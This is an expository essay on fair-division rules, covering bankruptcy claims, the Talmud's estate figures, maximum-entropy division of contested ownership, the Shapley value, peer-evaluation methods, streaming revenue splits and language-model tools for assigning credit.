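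Equal losses favours large claimants. It looks harsh in the bakery's case, where the miller gets nothing even though the fund is twice what the miller is owed, but it looks much better when the fund almost covers the claims. With $570,000 to divide, each creditor would lose $10,000 under equal losses, whereas equal awards would pay the miller and the landlord in full and make the bank bear the whole $30,000 shortfall.

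The Talmud rule works like equal awards when the fund is less than half the total claims, and like equal losses when it is more. Presumably people care most about getting something when the fund is small, and about what they are missing when it is large.

Gächter and Riedl's bargaining experiment provides a little evidence on which rule matches people's intuitions. The participants thought on average that the larger claimant should get about 62 to 64 per cent of the budget. This is between the 59.5 per cent that claimant would get under equal awards and the 66.7 per cent under the proportional rule. Equal losses and the contested garment rule would both give 70.2 per cent. One experiment with 90 people cannot settle the matter, and a larger shortage might have led to different answers.

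### The Talmud's figures

The contested garment rule comes from a case in the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law. Two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the second person, by claiming only half, concedes the other half, so the two divide only the disputed half equally. A related text uses the same reasoning for a case where one person claims everything and the other claims a third, so they get five sixths and one sixth.

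Elsewhere the Talmud deals with a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three women under their marriage contracts. It gives figures for three sizes of estate:

| Estate | Owed 100 | Owed 200 | Owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row looks like equal division and the last like proportional division, but the middle row fits neither. Commentators struggled with it for about two thousand years, and one modern scholar suggested that a copyist had made mistakes.

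*Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* recounts how Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler modeled the three cases as games in the 1980s and found that the nucleolus, a solution concept from 1969, gave exactly these numbers. The rabbis obviously hadn't used the nucleolus, so Aumann and Maschler looked for a simpler explanation and found it in the Talmud's rule for dividing the garment.

In the middle row, the first two women together receive 125. Under the contested garment rule, the first would claim 100 of this and so concede 25. The second, who is owed more than 125, would concede nothing. She would get the conceded 25, and they would split the contested 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75, as in the table. The first and third women also share 125, with the same result. The second and third share 150, which each of them claims in full, so they get 75 each. The rule also matches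 the table for every pair in the other two rows.

Aumann and Maschler proved that for any number of creditors, any debts and any estate, exactly one division passes this test for every pair. Aumann explains the proof by representing each creditor as a glass vessel that holds the amount of the debt, half in a chamber at the bottom and half in a chamber at the top, with a very thin neck between them. The vessels are equally tall and wide, so smaller debts have longer necks. Thin tubes connect the vessels at the bottom, so when the estate is poured in as liquid, it rises to the same level in all of them.

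With two vessels, the amounts exactly match the contested garment rule. With more, every pair still stands at the same level, so every pair divides its joint amount by that rule. At least one division therefore passes the test, and there cannot be a second. If the vessels are filled separately according to any division that passes, each pair must be level, so all of them are. Opening the tubes would then move no liquid, so the division must be the one the connected vessels give.

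This result concerns what the text means. Aumann says he and Maschler were looking for the method its author intended, not the most logical one. Many later rabbinic authorities disagreed with the figures, and the authoritative legal opinion favours dividing the estate of 200 equally. The Talmud rule's age is not a good enough reason for an arbiter to adopt it.

### What the rules guarantee

Economists compare rules by proving which properties, called axioms, each rule has. The pairwise test is a case of the best-known axiom, consistency. Suppose some claimants take their shares and leave, and the others pool their shares and apply the same rule again. Under a consistent rule, each of those remaining gets the same amount as before, so nobody has a reason to ask for a new calculation.

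*Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) lists the proportional, equal awards and equal losses rules as consistent too, so consistency alone does not favour the Talmud rule. The rules differ in how they divide money between two creditors. People who want consistency and think two creditors should divide money in proportion to their debts arrive at the proportional rule for any number of creditors, while those who prefer the contested garment rule for two arrive at the Talmud rule.

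Calo-Blanco (2026) notes in *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems* that the Talmud rule and at least four others give identical answers for two claimants. This means nobody can identify an arbiter's rule from two-person disputes alone, so a test needs at least three claimants.

Some axioms are easy to satisfy. All four rules treat equal claims equally. Under all of them, a larger fund never reduces anyone's share and a larger claim never brings its owner less, which is also why they can reward exaggeration. The rules differ on the following:

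| Property | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting or merging claims changes nothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paying in stages changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dividing the money and dividing the shortfall give the same result | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Each of *n* claimants gets at least 1/*n* of their claim or of the fund, whichever is smaller | No | Yes | No | Yes |
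| The part of a claim above the fund makes no difference | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Payment in stages matters because administrators often pay creditors before they have sold everything. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of axioms for cases where the size of the fund was estimated wrongly. Suppose the bakery's administrator divides $200,000 under the proportional, equal awards or equal losses rule, then finds another $200,000. If the administrator applies the same rule to the new money, based on what each creditor is still owed, each creditor's total will be the same as in a single division of $400,000.

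Under the Talmud rule, the shares can depend on whether the money arrives all at once or in parts. A single division of $400,000 gives the miller $50,000, the landlord $125,000 and the bank $225,000. Two divisions of $200,000 give them $75,000, $137,500 and $187,500 in total, so the bank gets $37,500 less. The administrator can avoid this by recalculating from the full $400,000 when the second part arrives and treating the first payment as an advance. Nobody will have to pay anything back, since a larger fund never reduces a share.

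The axiom about the shortfall is more abstract. With $400,000 to divide, the bakery's creditors are $200,000 short. The Talmud rule divides that shortfall into losses of $50,000, $75,000 and $75,000, the same amounts it would award from a fund of $200,000. The result is the same whether the arbiter divides the money or the losses. Dividing the money by equal awards gives the same result as dividing the shortfall by equal losses, and vice versa.

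The guaranteed minimum protects small creditors. If the bakery had only $100,000, each of the three would be sure of $33,333. The proportional rule would pay the miller only $16,667.

These properties can conflict. *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys theorems in which a short list of axioms leaves only one rule. Only the Talmud rule satisfies consistency, the guaranteed minimum and equal treatment of money and shortfall. If the last property is replaced with the requirement that new money can be paid out in a second stage, only equal awards remains. A consistent rule that guarantees the minimum therefore cannot both treat money and shortfall equally and allow this second stage. An institution that pays in stages and wants small creditors to be able to follow the arithmetic would probably choose equal awards.

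The theorems are certain, but they matter for fairness only if the axioms describe something the claimants care about. The miller, for example, might care a lot about a guaranteed minimum and not at all about the shortfall axiom.

### When the claims contradict each other

Unlike the bakery's three debts, rival claims to own the same thing cannot all be valid. Suppose a shared cellar holds 24 identical crates of wine, each with a single owner. Ana claims all 24, while Ben and Carl claim 12 each.

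The arbiter should use any evidence of who owns the crates. If a delivery note proves that Ben bought 12, he should get all 12. Division rules are for the crates whose ownership nobody can prove. One natural rule divides each crate equally among the people who claim it, with a result that depends on which crates Ben and Carl are claiming.

If Ben and Carl claim the same 12 crates, Ana takes the other 12, which only she claims, and all three split the contested 12 equally. Ana gets 16 crates and Ben and Carl get 4 each, or 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the wine. If Ben and Carl claim different dozens, every crate has two claimants, Ana and one of the men. Ana then gets 12 crates and the men get 6 each, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

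Ana's share differs by four crates between the two cases, and we cannot tell which case applies from the sizes of the claims alone. With two claimants, the sizes determine the overlap. For example, if one person claims all of a garment and another claims half, their claims must overlap by half. The contested garment rule therefore suits both debts and ownership, but with three or more claimants, debts and ownership need different rules.

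The Talmud rule gives 12, 6 and 6 whether or not the dozens overlap. It can be wrong even when the overlap is known. If Carl also claims all 24 crates, each of the 12 crates Ben claims has three claimants, whichever 12 they are, so Ben should get a third of them, or 4. As Abraham and Avraham-Re'em point out, the Talmud rule still gives him a quarter of the total, or 6.

An arbiter can often avoid the problem by asking Ben and Carl to mark their crates. Sometimes they can't, perhaps because each remembers only that he paid for half of the wine. In a work published in 1902, the Talmudist Diskin proposed an answer for a garment claimed by three people, one claiming all of it and the other two claiming half each. His answer applies directly to the wine.

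Diskin's starting point is that Ben, who concedes half of the wine, cannot say which half Carl means. Ben therefore takes Carl's claim to cover half of the crates that Ben claims and half of those that Ben concedes. This divides the cellar into four equal groups:

1. Only Ana claims the first six crates, so she takes all of them.
2. Ana and Ben claim the next six and get three each.
3. Ana and Carl claim another six and get three each.
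4. All three claim the last six and get two each.

Ana gets 14 crates (7/12 of the wine), and Ben and Carl get 5 each (5/24). This division is halfway between the two extreme cases because Diskin's overlap of six crates is halfway between none and twelve.

In statistical terms, Diskin assumed that the claims are independent, so whether Ben claims a crate has no bearing on whether Carl does. This works only when someone claims everything. Say there are 60 crates of wine, and Ana claims 36, Ben 36 and Carl 24. If the claims were independent, the unclaimed share would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6 per cent. Nearly six crates would have no owner, although everyone agrees that every crate belongs to one of the three.

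O'Neill considered a method that repeats the random process on the unclaimed part until nothing remains. This method treats people as if they had claimed more than they did, which O'Neill called a serious flaw. Ana claimed 60 per cent of the wine but would be treated as claiming about 66 per cent.

Abraham and Avraham-Re'em repaired it with their maximum-entropy rule. Entropy here measures how spread out a set of possibilities is. The rule uses the pattern of overlap with the highest entropy among those that match the sizes of the claims and leave no crate unclaimed. This choice adds as few assumptions as possible to the known facts. The rule then divides each crate equally among its claimants.

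To calculate it, write *w*ᵢ for the fraction of the object that claimant *i* claims. When the fractions add up to more than 1, there is exactly one number *c* above 0 and no greater than 1 that satisfies

*c* = 1 − (1 − *cw*₁)(1 − *cw*₂) … (1 − *cw*ₙ).

Abraham and Avraham-Re'em call *c* the overlap factor. The method multiplies every claimed fraction by *c* and calculates the overlaps as if these reduced claims were independent. It then drops the part that nobody claims and divides the sizes of the other parts by *c* so that they cover the whole object. Each claimant's parts then add up to exactly the fraction they claimed.

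For the 60 crates, the fractions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and *c* is 5/6. The reduced fractions are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, which produce these groups:

| Who claims the crates | Crates | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Ben | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Only Carl | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Ana and Ben | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ana and Carl | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben and Carl | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
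| All three | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 23 | 23 | 14 |

The Talmud rule would give 24, 24 and 12, and the proportional rule 22.5, 22.5 and 15. When someone claims the whole object, *c* equals 1 and the maximum-entropy rule gives Diskin's answer. With two claimants, it gives the same division as the contested garment rule.

Abraham and Avraham-Re'em also derive the rule without mentioning entropy. They require that if someone cuts the object into the part that Ana claims and the part that she does not, and divides each part separately with the other claims scaled to fit, the two results add up to the original division. Theirs is the only rule that meets this requirement while also allocating everything, treating equal claims equally and giving nothing to people who claim nothing.

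This rule gives up ordinary consistency, meaning that if one person leaves with their share, dividing the remainder again can change what the others get. In the cellar with 24 crates, suppose Carl leaves with his 5, so 19 remain. Ben claims 12 of them and concedes the other 7 to Ana. Splitting the 12 equally gives Ana 13 and Ben 6, which is one more crate than Ben got in the original division. An arbiter using this rule should therefore make clear that the division will not be redone when someone leaves.

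The rule also relies on the claims being unrelated. Ben and Carl probably mean the same crates if they both base their claims on the same invoice, but they mean different ones if they are brothers who inherited half each. The maximum-entropy rule is a sensible default when the arbiter knows nothing about the overlap, but asking Ben and Carl which crates they mean could help more than the formula.

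### Choosing the rule before the amounts are known

Of the bakery's creditors, the miller gets most under equal awards, the landlord under the Talmud rule and the bank under equal losses. Once they know these figures, each is likely to argue for the rule that pays them most, because people readily believe that what suits them is fair. It is better to set the rule in the contract, the statute or the arbiter's instructions, before anyone knows whether their claim will be large or small.

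The choice of rule is often narrower than it seems, because insolvency law may rank some creditors ahead of others, and a rule then applies only among creditors of the same rank. Calo-Blanco gives the example of government claims, which the law treats differently from private ones. The people choosing a rule can also ask whether the claims could all be valid, whether the money will arrive in stages, whether claimants can sell or split their claims, and whether a small claimant who got nothing would be in serious trouble. They should test each rule on invented cases with small, medium and large funds, because a rule that looks reasonable for one fund can look very strange for another.

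If the same people will face shortages repeatedly, they should decide whether past losses count. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues propose adding each claimant's earlier shortfalls to the present claim before applying the division rule, while capping each person's share at the present claim. Suppose two university departments each ask for $100,000 from a budget of $100,000 in each of two years. In the first year, one gets $30,000 and the other $70,000, so their shortfalls are $70,000 and $30,000. In the second year, their adjusted claims are therefore $170,000 and $130,000, and the proportional rule gives them about $56,667 and $43,333.

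Claimants who cannot agree on a rule might select one by averaging their choices. Zumer and colleagues describe a procedure by Bouwhuis and others that numbers a family of rules from 0 (equal losses) to 1 (equal awards), with the Talmud rule at one half. Each claimant names a number, and the average determines which rule is used. With two claimants, every equilibrium (a pair of numbers where neither claimant would gain by changing only their own) produces the Talmud rule's division. Anyone who sets up the procedure for two well-informed claimants is therefore in effect choosing that division for them, even though the claimants pick the numbers.

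The same is true of an arbiter that has no stated rule and splits the difference. Suppose two people claim *c*₁ and *c*₂, neither of which exceeds the fund *E*. The first demands *c*₁, and the second would leave the first *E* − *c*₂. Splitting the difference gives the first (*E* + *c*₁ − *c*₂)/2, which is the contested garment formula from the Talmud. The arbiter is therefore using that rule even if nobody has told the parties.

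With three claimants, the result depends on which proposals the arbiter averages. Suppose each of the bakery's creditors proposes to take as much as possible and split any remainder equally between the other two. The miller proposes $100,000 for itself and $50,000 for each of the others, while the landlord and the bank each propose to take the whole $200,000. The average gives the miller $33,333 and the others $83,333 each. If the miller had instead proposed to split the remainder in proportion to the other two debts, the landlord would get $80,000 and the bank $86,667.

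An arbiter could also compromise by averaging the results of two respectable rules, but the remaining claimants' shares can then change after one claimant is paid and leaves. Averaging the proportional rule and equal awards gives the miller $50,000, the landlord $66,667 and the bank $83,333. If the miller leaves with the $50,000, and the landlord and the bank ask the arbiter to divide the remaining $150,000 by the same method, the landlord gets $67,500, a gain of $833 for no good reason.

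*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise without this defect. Everyone first receives a fixed minimum, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and then shares the rest in proportion to what they are still owed. English football's Premier League similarly combines equal payments to all clubs with payments for performance. With a minimum of $40,000, the bakery's creditors get the same $50,000, $66,667 and $83,333, but the landlord's share now stays the same after the miller leaves. Someone has to set the minimum, but the creditors can see it and argue about it.

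For the catering partners, an average would hide a larger choice about how to weigh capital against work. Leaving aside the loan and the van, the midpoint between the agreement's division and a division by hours worked is $55,000 for Ruth, $35,000 for Omar and $30,000 for Lena. An AI arbiter that proposed these figures would be giving capital and work equal weight, which the agreement does not provide for and none of the partners has argued for.

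## Dividing credit and revenue from joint work

Ruth's capital paid for the catering firm's kitchen, and Lena did the cooking. Either contribution would have earned little without the other, so nobody can look at the firm's income and separate the part that came from capital from the part that came from work.

In joint work, how much one person contributes depends on who else takes part, so the separate contributions can add up to more or less than what the group produced. Debts are simpler, since the bakery owed its miller $100,000 no matter what it owed its landlord.

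Suppose Ada designs a board game. She could make $30,000 by selling it herself. She and Bram, who owns a small factory, could make $90,000, and she and Cleo, an illustrator, could make $60,000. All three could make $120,000. Without Ada there is no game, so Bram and Cleo would make nothing, separately or together.

Working alone, Ada would have made $30,000 and Bram and Cleo nothing. If we instead measure each person's contribution by what the team would lose if they left, Ada contributes $120,000, Bram $60,000 and Cleo $30,000, which adds up to $210,000. Neither total equals the $120,000 to be divided, so we can't use either set of figures as the shares.

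### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing credit for joint work. It supposes that the team forms one person at a time, and it credits each person with the amount they add when they join. Because this amount depends on the order in which people join, the method averages it over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Ada adds | Bram adds | Cleo adds |
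|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Bram, Cleo | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Ada, Cleo, Bram | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Bram, Ada, Cleo | $90,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Bram, Cleo, Ada | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Cleo, Ada, Bram | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Cleo, Bram, Ada | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $75,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |

Write *v*(*S*) for what a group *S* could make by itself, *n* for the number of people and *P*ᵢ for the people who arrive before person *i*. The share of person *i* is

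φᵢ = (1/*n*!) · Σ [*v*(*P*ᵢ ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*ᵢ)],

where the sum covers all *n*! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this as a person's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

We can check the result another way. The first $30,000 is Ada's alone. Working with Bram brings in another $60,000, which Ada and Bram split equally, and working with Cleo brings in another $30,000, which Ada and Cleo split equally. Ada therefore gets $30,000 + $30,000 + $15,000 = $75,000.

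The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to what the whole team makes.
- **Symmetry:** two people who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** if a team has two projects, dividing the income from each and adding up the shares gives the same result as dividing the total.

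It is hard to see why fairness requires linearity, though it is convenient for accountants. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces both linearity and the null player axiom with a monotonicity condition: if what a person adds to each group stays the same or rises, that person's share should not fall. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this condition again leaves only the Shapley value.

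### Arguing about what would have happened

Now suppose Ada tells the arbiter that a large retailer was interested in her game before she met the others, and that she would have made $60,000 alone. Nobody disputes the $120,000 or who did which work. But if the arbiter believes her, the shares become $85,000 for Ada, $25,000 for Bram and $10,000 for Cleo. The dispute has moved from the shares to what Ada would have earned alone, and an AI arbiter could easily be swayed by whoever gives the most persuasive account of that.

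Ada and Bram can do this too. If both say they could have made the full $120,000 without Cleo, and the arbiter believes them, Cleo's share falls from $15,000 to $5,000 and Ada and Bram each gain $5,000. So two of the three people who know the business have a reason to tell the same false story.

*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) rejects the Shapley value for teams like this because, when contributions are a matter of opinion, what a person adds to a group can't be defined objectively. Evidence such as Ada's earlier sales, the retailer's emails or the price of hiring another illustrator can help, but none of it will show exactly what Ada would have made.

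One reply is that anyone who divides money by contribution has to make assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, and the Shapley value at least makes them visible. An arbiter can publish a figure for each of the seven possible groups, and Cleo can challenge any she thinks is wrong. Averaging also reduces the effect of a mistake, so an error of $30,000 in the estimate of Ada's solo earnings changes her share by $10,000. If the arbiter knows only that she would have made between $30,000 and $60,000 alone, her share is between $75,000 and $85,000, and the three could negotiate within that range.

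Simpler rules need fewer guesses, but more money can depend on each guess. The arbiter could pay each person what they would have made alone and split the rest equally:

| Rule | If Ada alone would have made $30,000 | If Ada alone would have made $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $40,000 / $40,000 / $40,000 | $40,000 / $40,000 / $40,000 |
| Solo earnings, then an equal split of the rest | $60,000 / $30,000 / $30,000 | $80,000 / $20,000 / $20,000 |
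| Shapley value | $75,000 / $30,000 / $15,000 | $85,000 / $25,000 / $10,000 |

The shares are listed in the order Ada, Bram, Cleo. The middle rule ignores what the pairs could have made, and Ada gains $20,000 from her story instead of $10,000. An equal split gives her no reason to tell it, though she might then refuse to join the team.

Large teams can form too many groups to evaluate each one. Three people can form seven groups, but ten can form 1,023 and thirty can form more than a billion. The usual solution is to average over a random sample of orders. In Ada's case, an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about $3,800, and one from 10,000 orders by about $380. Researchers are still improving these estimates, for example in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026).

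Sampling works well when a computer can look up or calculate what each group is worth, but it helps much less when a person has to judge it. For a team of twenty colleagues, even 100 random orders could require someone to judge the worth of about 1,900 hypothetical teams.

### Effort, need and what neutral people choose

The Shapley value does not account for effort or need. Ada's and Cleo's shares would be the same even if Ada thought of the game in a weekend, Cleo spent a year on the drawings, and Cleo had rent to pay. Defenders usually reply that the rule measures contribution to the result, and that an institution can provide for effort or need separately, perhaps with a minimum payment.

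De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, tested how people with no stake in the money would divide it. In their main experiment, three participants took a quiz that determined the contents of their "electronic baskets". The other participants saw what each combination of baskets was worth and decided how to divide the total among the three.

On average, people's decisions fitted a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value, with about 37 per cent of the weight on the Shapley value. The results were much the same when participants received their baskets at random. People also gave money to participants whose baskets added no value to any combination, which violates the null player axiom.

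Another version used a story about three musicians. They earn $900 as a trio. As duos, the first and second would earn $800, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None of them can perform alone. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200. People gave the Shapley value about 50% more weight in these stories than in the quiz, which would mean a split of roughly $355, $300 and $245.

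These choices were hypothetical, but the pattern held in all three versions. An arbiter that applies the pure Shapley value will probably seem harsh to many people. A mixture may be easier to accept, but the people involved should know the weight it uses, since the experiments don't support using the same weight in every dispute.

### Letting colleagues judge one another

Sometimes only the team members know who did what. If they are asked to divide the credit among everyone, themselves included, each does best by claiming all of it, as *Learning in teams* (2019) points out in the case of student projects.

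A better method is to ask people only about their colleagues. *Impartial division of a dollar* (De Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) sets two main requirements for such a method. A person's opinion must not affect their own share, and if some division agrees with everyone's opinions, the method must produce that division.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay have a $12,000 bonus to divide. Dana says Eli deserves twice as much as Fay. Eli says Dana deserves three times as much as Fay, and Fay says Dana deserves one and a half times as much as Eli. The only division that fits all three opinions gives Dana $6,000, Eli $4,000 and Fay $2,000.

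To calculate Dana's share, take what Eli deserves relative to Dana in Fay's opinion (2/3) and what Fay deserves relative to Dana in Eli's opinion (1/3). Dana's fraction is

1 / (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

Dana's own opinion does not appear in the formula. The other two shares work the same way.

If Dana instead says that Eli and Fay deserve the same, Dana still gets $6,000, but Eli gets $3,429 and Fay $2,400, which leaves $171. De Clippel and colleagues proved that with three people, this is the only method that meets both requirements, and that it always leaves some money undivided when the opinions are inconsistent with one another. The team would have to give the remainder to someone else, such as a charity, because if they kept it, their opinions could affect their own pay.

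With four or more people, the method can distribute everything. It divides the money into equal parts and labels one with each person's name. For Dana's part, it ignores Dana's opinion, uses the other opinions to work out shares for everyone else, and gives Dana what is left. It does the same for each of the other parts, and nobody's opinion affects their own total.

A simpler method is for each person to divide a third of the $12,000 between the other two. It also keeps people's opinions from affecting their own pay, and it never leaves money over. But if Dana, Eli and Fay hold the opinions that fit together perfectly, it pays them $5,400, $4,267 and $2,333, which is not the division they all agree on.

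Spliddit, a free website for fair division, has offered a tool that asks people only about their colleagues' work. Its co-creator Ariel Procaccia told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2014) that nobody can game it, because people's reports cannot change their own shares.

They can still change other people's shares. If Dana dislikes Eli and says that Fay deserves 100 times as much as Eli, the three-person formula cuts Eli's share from $4,000 to $117 and leaves Dana's unchanged. Two people can also help each other. If Eli and Fay agree to say that Dana deserves no more than either of them, Eli's share rises from $4,000 to $4,800 and Fay's from $2,000 to $3,000, while Dana's falls to $4,000.

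In *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations*, Carvalho and Larson (2013) found that their own system of direct peer evaluation was vulnerable to collusion. They proposed an alternative that resists collusion by asking people to predict how the others will rate someone.

Larger groups have some protection against spiteful members. In simulations for an earlier version of their paper, de Clippel, Moulin and colleagues (2006) compared ways of combining several opinions about the same pair of people. When everyone was honest but made mistakes, the arithmetic mean was the most accurate method for groups of more than four, and the median was almost as accurate. The median was much harder for one malicious member to manipulate, so it is probably the safer choice when colleagues are on bad terms.

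### Museum passes and music subscriptions

Museums that sell a joint pass have much better evidence than Ada's team, because they can record where each visitor went. Suppose a pass costs $60. One visitor goes only to the art museum, and another goes to the art, maritime and puppet museums. Splitting the price of each pass equally among the museums its holder visited gives the art museum $80 and the others $20 each. Splitting the combined $120 in proportion to visits gives the art museum $60 and the others $30 each.

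Dividing the revenue from each museum pass equally among the museums its holder visited gives each museum its Shapley value, assuming the holder would have bought the pass only if it covered all of them. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em treat this division as the benchmark when the museums have full visit records. If the museums know only the total number of visits to each one, they have to estimate which combinations of museums pass holders visited, for instance with the maximum-entropy rule.

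Music platforms face the same choice with much more money. They pass on about 65 to 70 per cent of their revenue to artists and record labels, according to Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms*. Their example has two artists and three listeners. The first listener plays Artist 1 100 times, the second plays Artist 2 10 times, and the third plays Artist 1 10 times and Artist 2 20 times. If each listener puts $10 into the pool, the artists get:

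| Rule | How it works | Artist 1 | Artist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | Divides the pool by total plays | $23.57 | $6.43 |
| User-centric | Divides each listener's $10 by that listener's plays | $13.33 | $16.67 |
| Equal split per listener | Divides each listener's $10 equally among the artists they played | $15.00 | $15.00 |

Most platforms have used the pro rata rule, under which the second listener's plays bring Artist 2 only $2.14. The rest of that listener's $10 in effect pays for other people's listening. Defenders of the rule can reply that every play earns the same amount, whoever is listening.

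A platform cannot treat all plays and all listeners equally. If every play counts the same, someone who plays two artists once each has twice the influence of someone who plays one artist once. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero proved that no rule can avoid this conflict if it pays nothing to artists without plays and gives the same result whether the platform counts its listeners together or in separate groups.

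The pro rata rule and the equal split per listener are both Shapley values, based on different assumptions about what a group of artists is worth. Pro rata assumes a group is worth the number of plays it attracts, while the equal split assumes a listener pays only if the platform has every artist they play. A platform that promised to pay artists their Shapley value would still have to tell them which assumption it was using.

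The rules also create different opportunities for fraud. Say a third artist opens a fake account, pays $10 and plays their own song 1,000 times. The pool is now $40, and under pro rata the fraudster gets $35.09 of it. Under either of the other rules, the fake account can return no more than the $10 it cost. Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues showed in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* that a rule widely used on streaming platforms fails to prevent fraud and makes manipulation computationally hard to detect. Under the equal split, one accidental play counts as much as 100 deliberate ones, so a misleading song title could be profitable.

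Streaming platforms have tried to fix flaws in their rules. Spotify announced in 2023 that tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays would earn nothing. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero object that an artist might have 800 plays from two devoted listeners who play nobody else, and both may cancel their subscriptions if the artist leaves. They suggest applying a threshold to each listener's plays instead. Deezer has introduced a limit of 1,000 counted plays per user. Such a limit is unnecessary under rules that give each listener the same total influence.

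### AI systems that assign credit

Few researchers have published tests of AI systems that assign credit. The work from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns research papers, software projects and teams of AI agents. In the tests below, no researchers asked a model to divide authorship among the people who wrote a paper, or payment among people whose data trained a model.

Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026), in *From Citations to Contributions*, used language models to divide a paper's credit between its own ideas and the works it cites. A model estimates how important each section is to the paper, each paragraph to its section, and each passage about other works to its paragraph. If a section gets 20 per cent of the credit, a paragraph gets 30 per cent of that, and a passage citing three works gets half of the paragraph's share, each cited work receives 1 per cent of the paper's credit. The researchers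 considered using the Shapley value, but it would have required versions of the paper written without some of its sources, which do not exist.

They compared the models' scores with human judgements on 50 papers. Citation counts matched those judgements poorly, while even a small model that can run on an ordinary computer did reasonably well. Two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, agreed strongly with the human annotators. But the method measures how much of the text's importance lies in the passages about a source, so a work that supplied a paper's central idea may get almost nothing if the paper acknowledges it in only half a sentence.

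Ada's team can't rerun the year without Cleo to see what would have happened, but a similar test is sometimes possible with a team of AI agents. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that restarts the team from an earlier point in the agents' shared record. Comparing the outcomes shows how much a particular message mattered.

Researchers disagree about whether contributions should be judged by comparison with hypothetical teams. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's contribution depends on the workflow, including who passed information to whom, and looks for it in the messages the agents actually exchanged.

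*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) used rankings from GPT-4o to train individual rewards for agents in a simulated rescue. The rewards penalised an agent that did nothing special while its teammate made progress. This may discourage laziness in a simulation, but in a human team it could punish someone who was sensibly waiting for a colleague to finish.

The most ambitious test with real money is Deep Funding, which supports the open-source software behind the blockchain network Ethereum. AI models propose how much credit each project deserves, and human jurors judge the proposals. According to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), Deep Funding began with a $200,000 prize pool and aimed to divide credit among about 30 main projects and some 5,000 pieces of software they depend on. A later round had $350,000 to allocate. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that model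 builders bet on how expert judges would value each project, and make or lose money depending on whether they move the market price towards the judges' valuations.

The shortage of human judgements is a serious limitation. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* had to assign 3,677 weights but had jury weights for only 162 of them, covering three projects. When tested on a project it had not trained on, the entrant's model was off by an average of 0.0151 per weight. That is a large error, because each project's weights add up to 1 and the average jury weight was only about 0.019. An error of that size would send roughly 40 per cent of a project's money to different recipients from those the jury chose.

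The jurors may not be fully independent of the models either. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the jurors' voting software, describes an AI system that suggests weights to help them vote. If jurors start from a model's suggestion, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the suggestion was right. The organisers could measure this effect by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors.

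## Dividing goods that people value differently

The rules for debts and joint income divide money, and $100 is worth the same amount whoever gets it. But people value the same goods differently, which makes a division harder to judge but can also leave everyone with more than half of what they wanted.

Suppose Greta and Hugo inherit their mother's house, boat and paintings in equal shares. Each spreads 100 points over the items to show how much they want them:

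| | House | Boat | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Hugo | 50 | 30 | 20 |

For now, assume that both are honest and that several items together are worth the sum of their points.

### Standards for a fair division

Economists use four main standards:

- Proportional: each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own valuation.
- Envy-free: nobody prefers another person's share to their own.
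- Equitable: everyone values their own share equally highly.
- Efficient: no other division would make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

With two people, proportional and envy-free divisions are the same. If Greta has at least 50 of her 100 points, Hugo's share is worth at most 50 to her. With three people, someone could receive what they consider 35 per cent of the value and still envy a sibling whose share they value at 50 per cent.

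An arbiter can check for envy using only each person's own points, but an equitable division requires comparing Greta's points with Hugo's, which is more questionable. Each has 100 points to assign, so the comparison treats them as caring equally about the estate, even if Hugo grew up in the house and Greta barely knew it.

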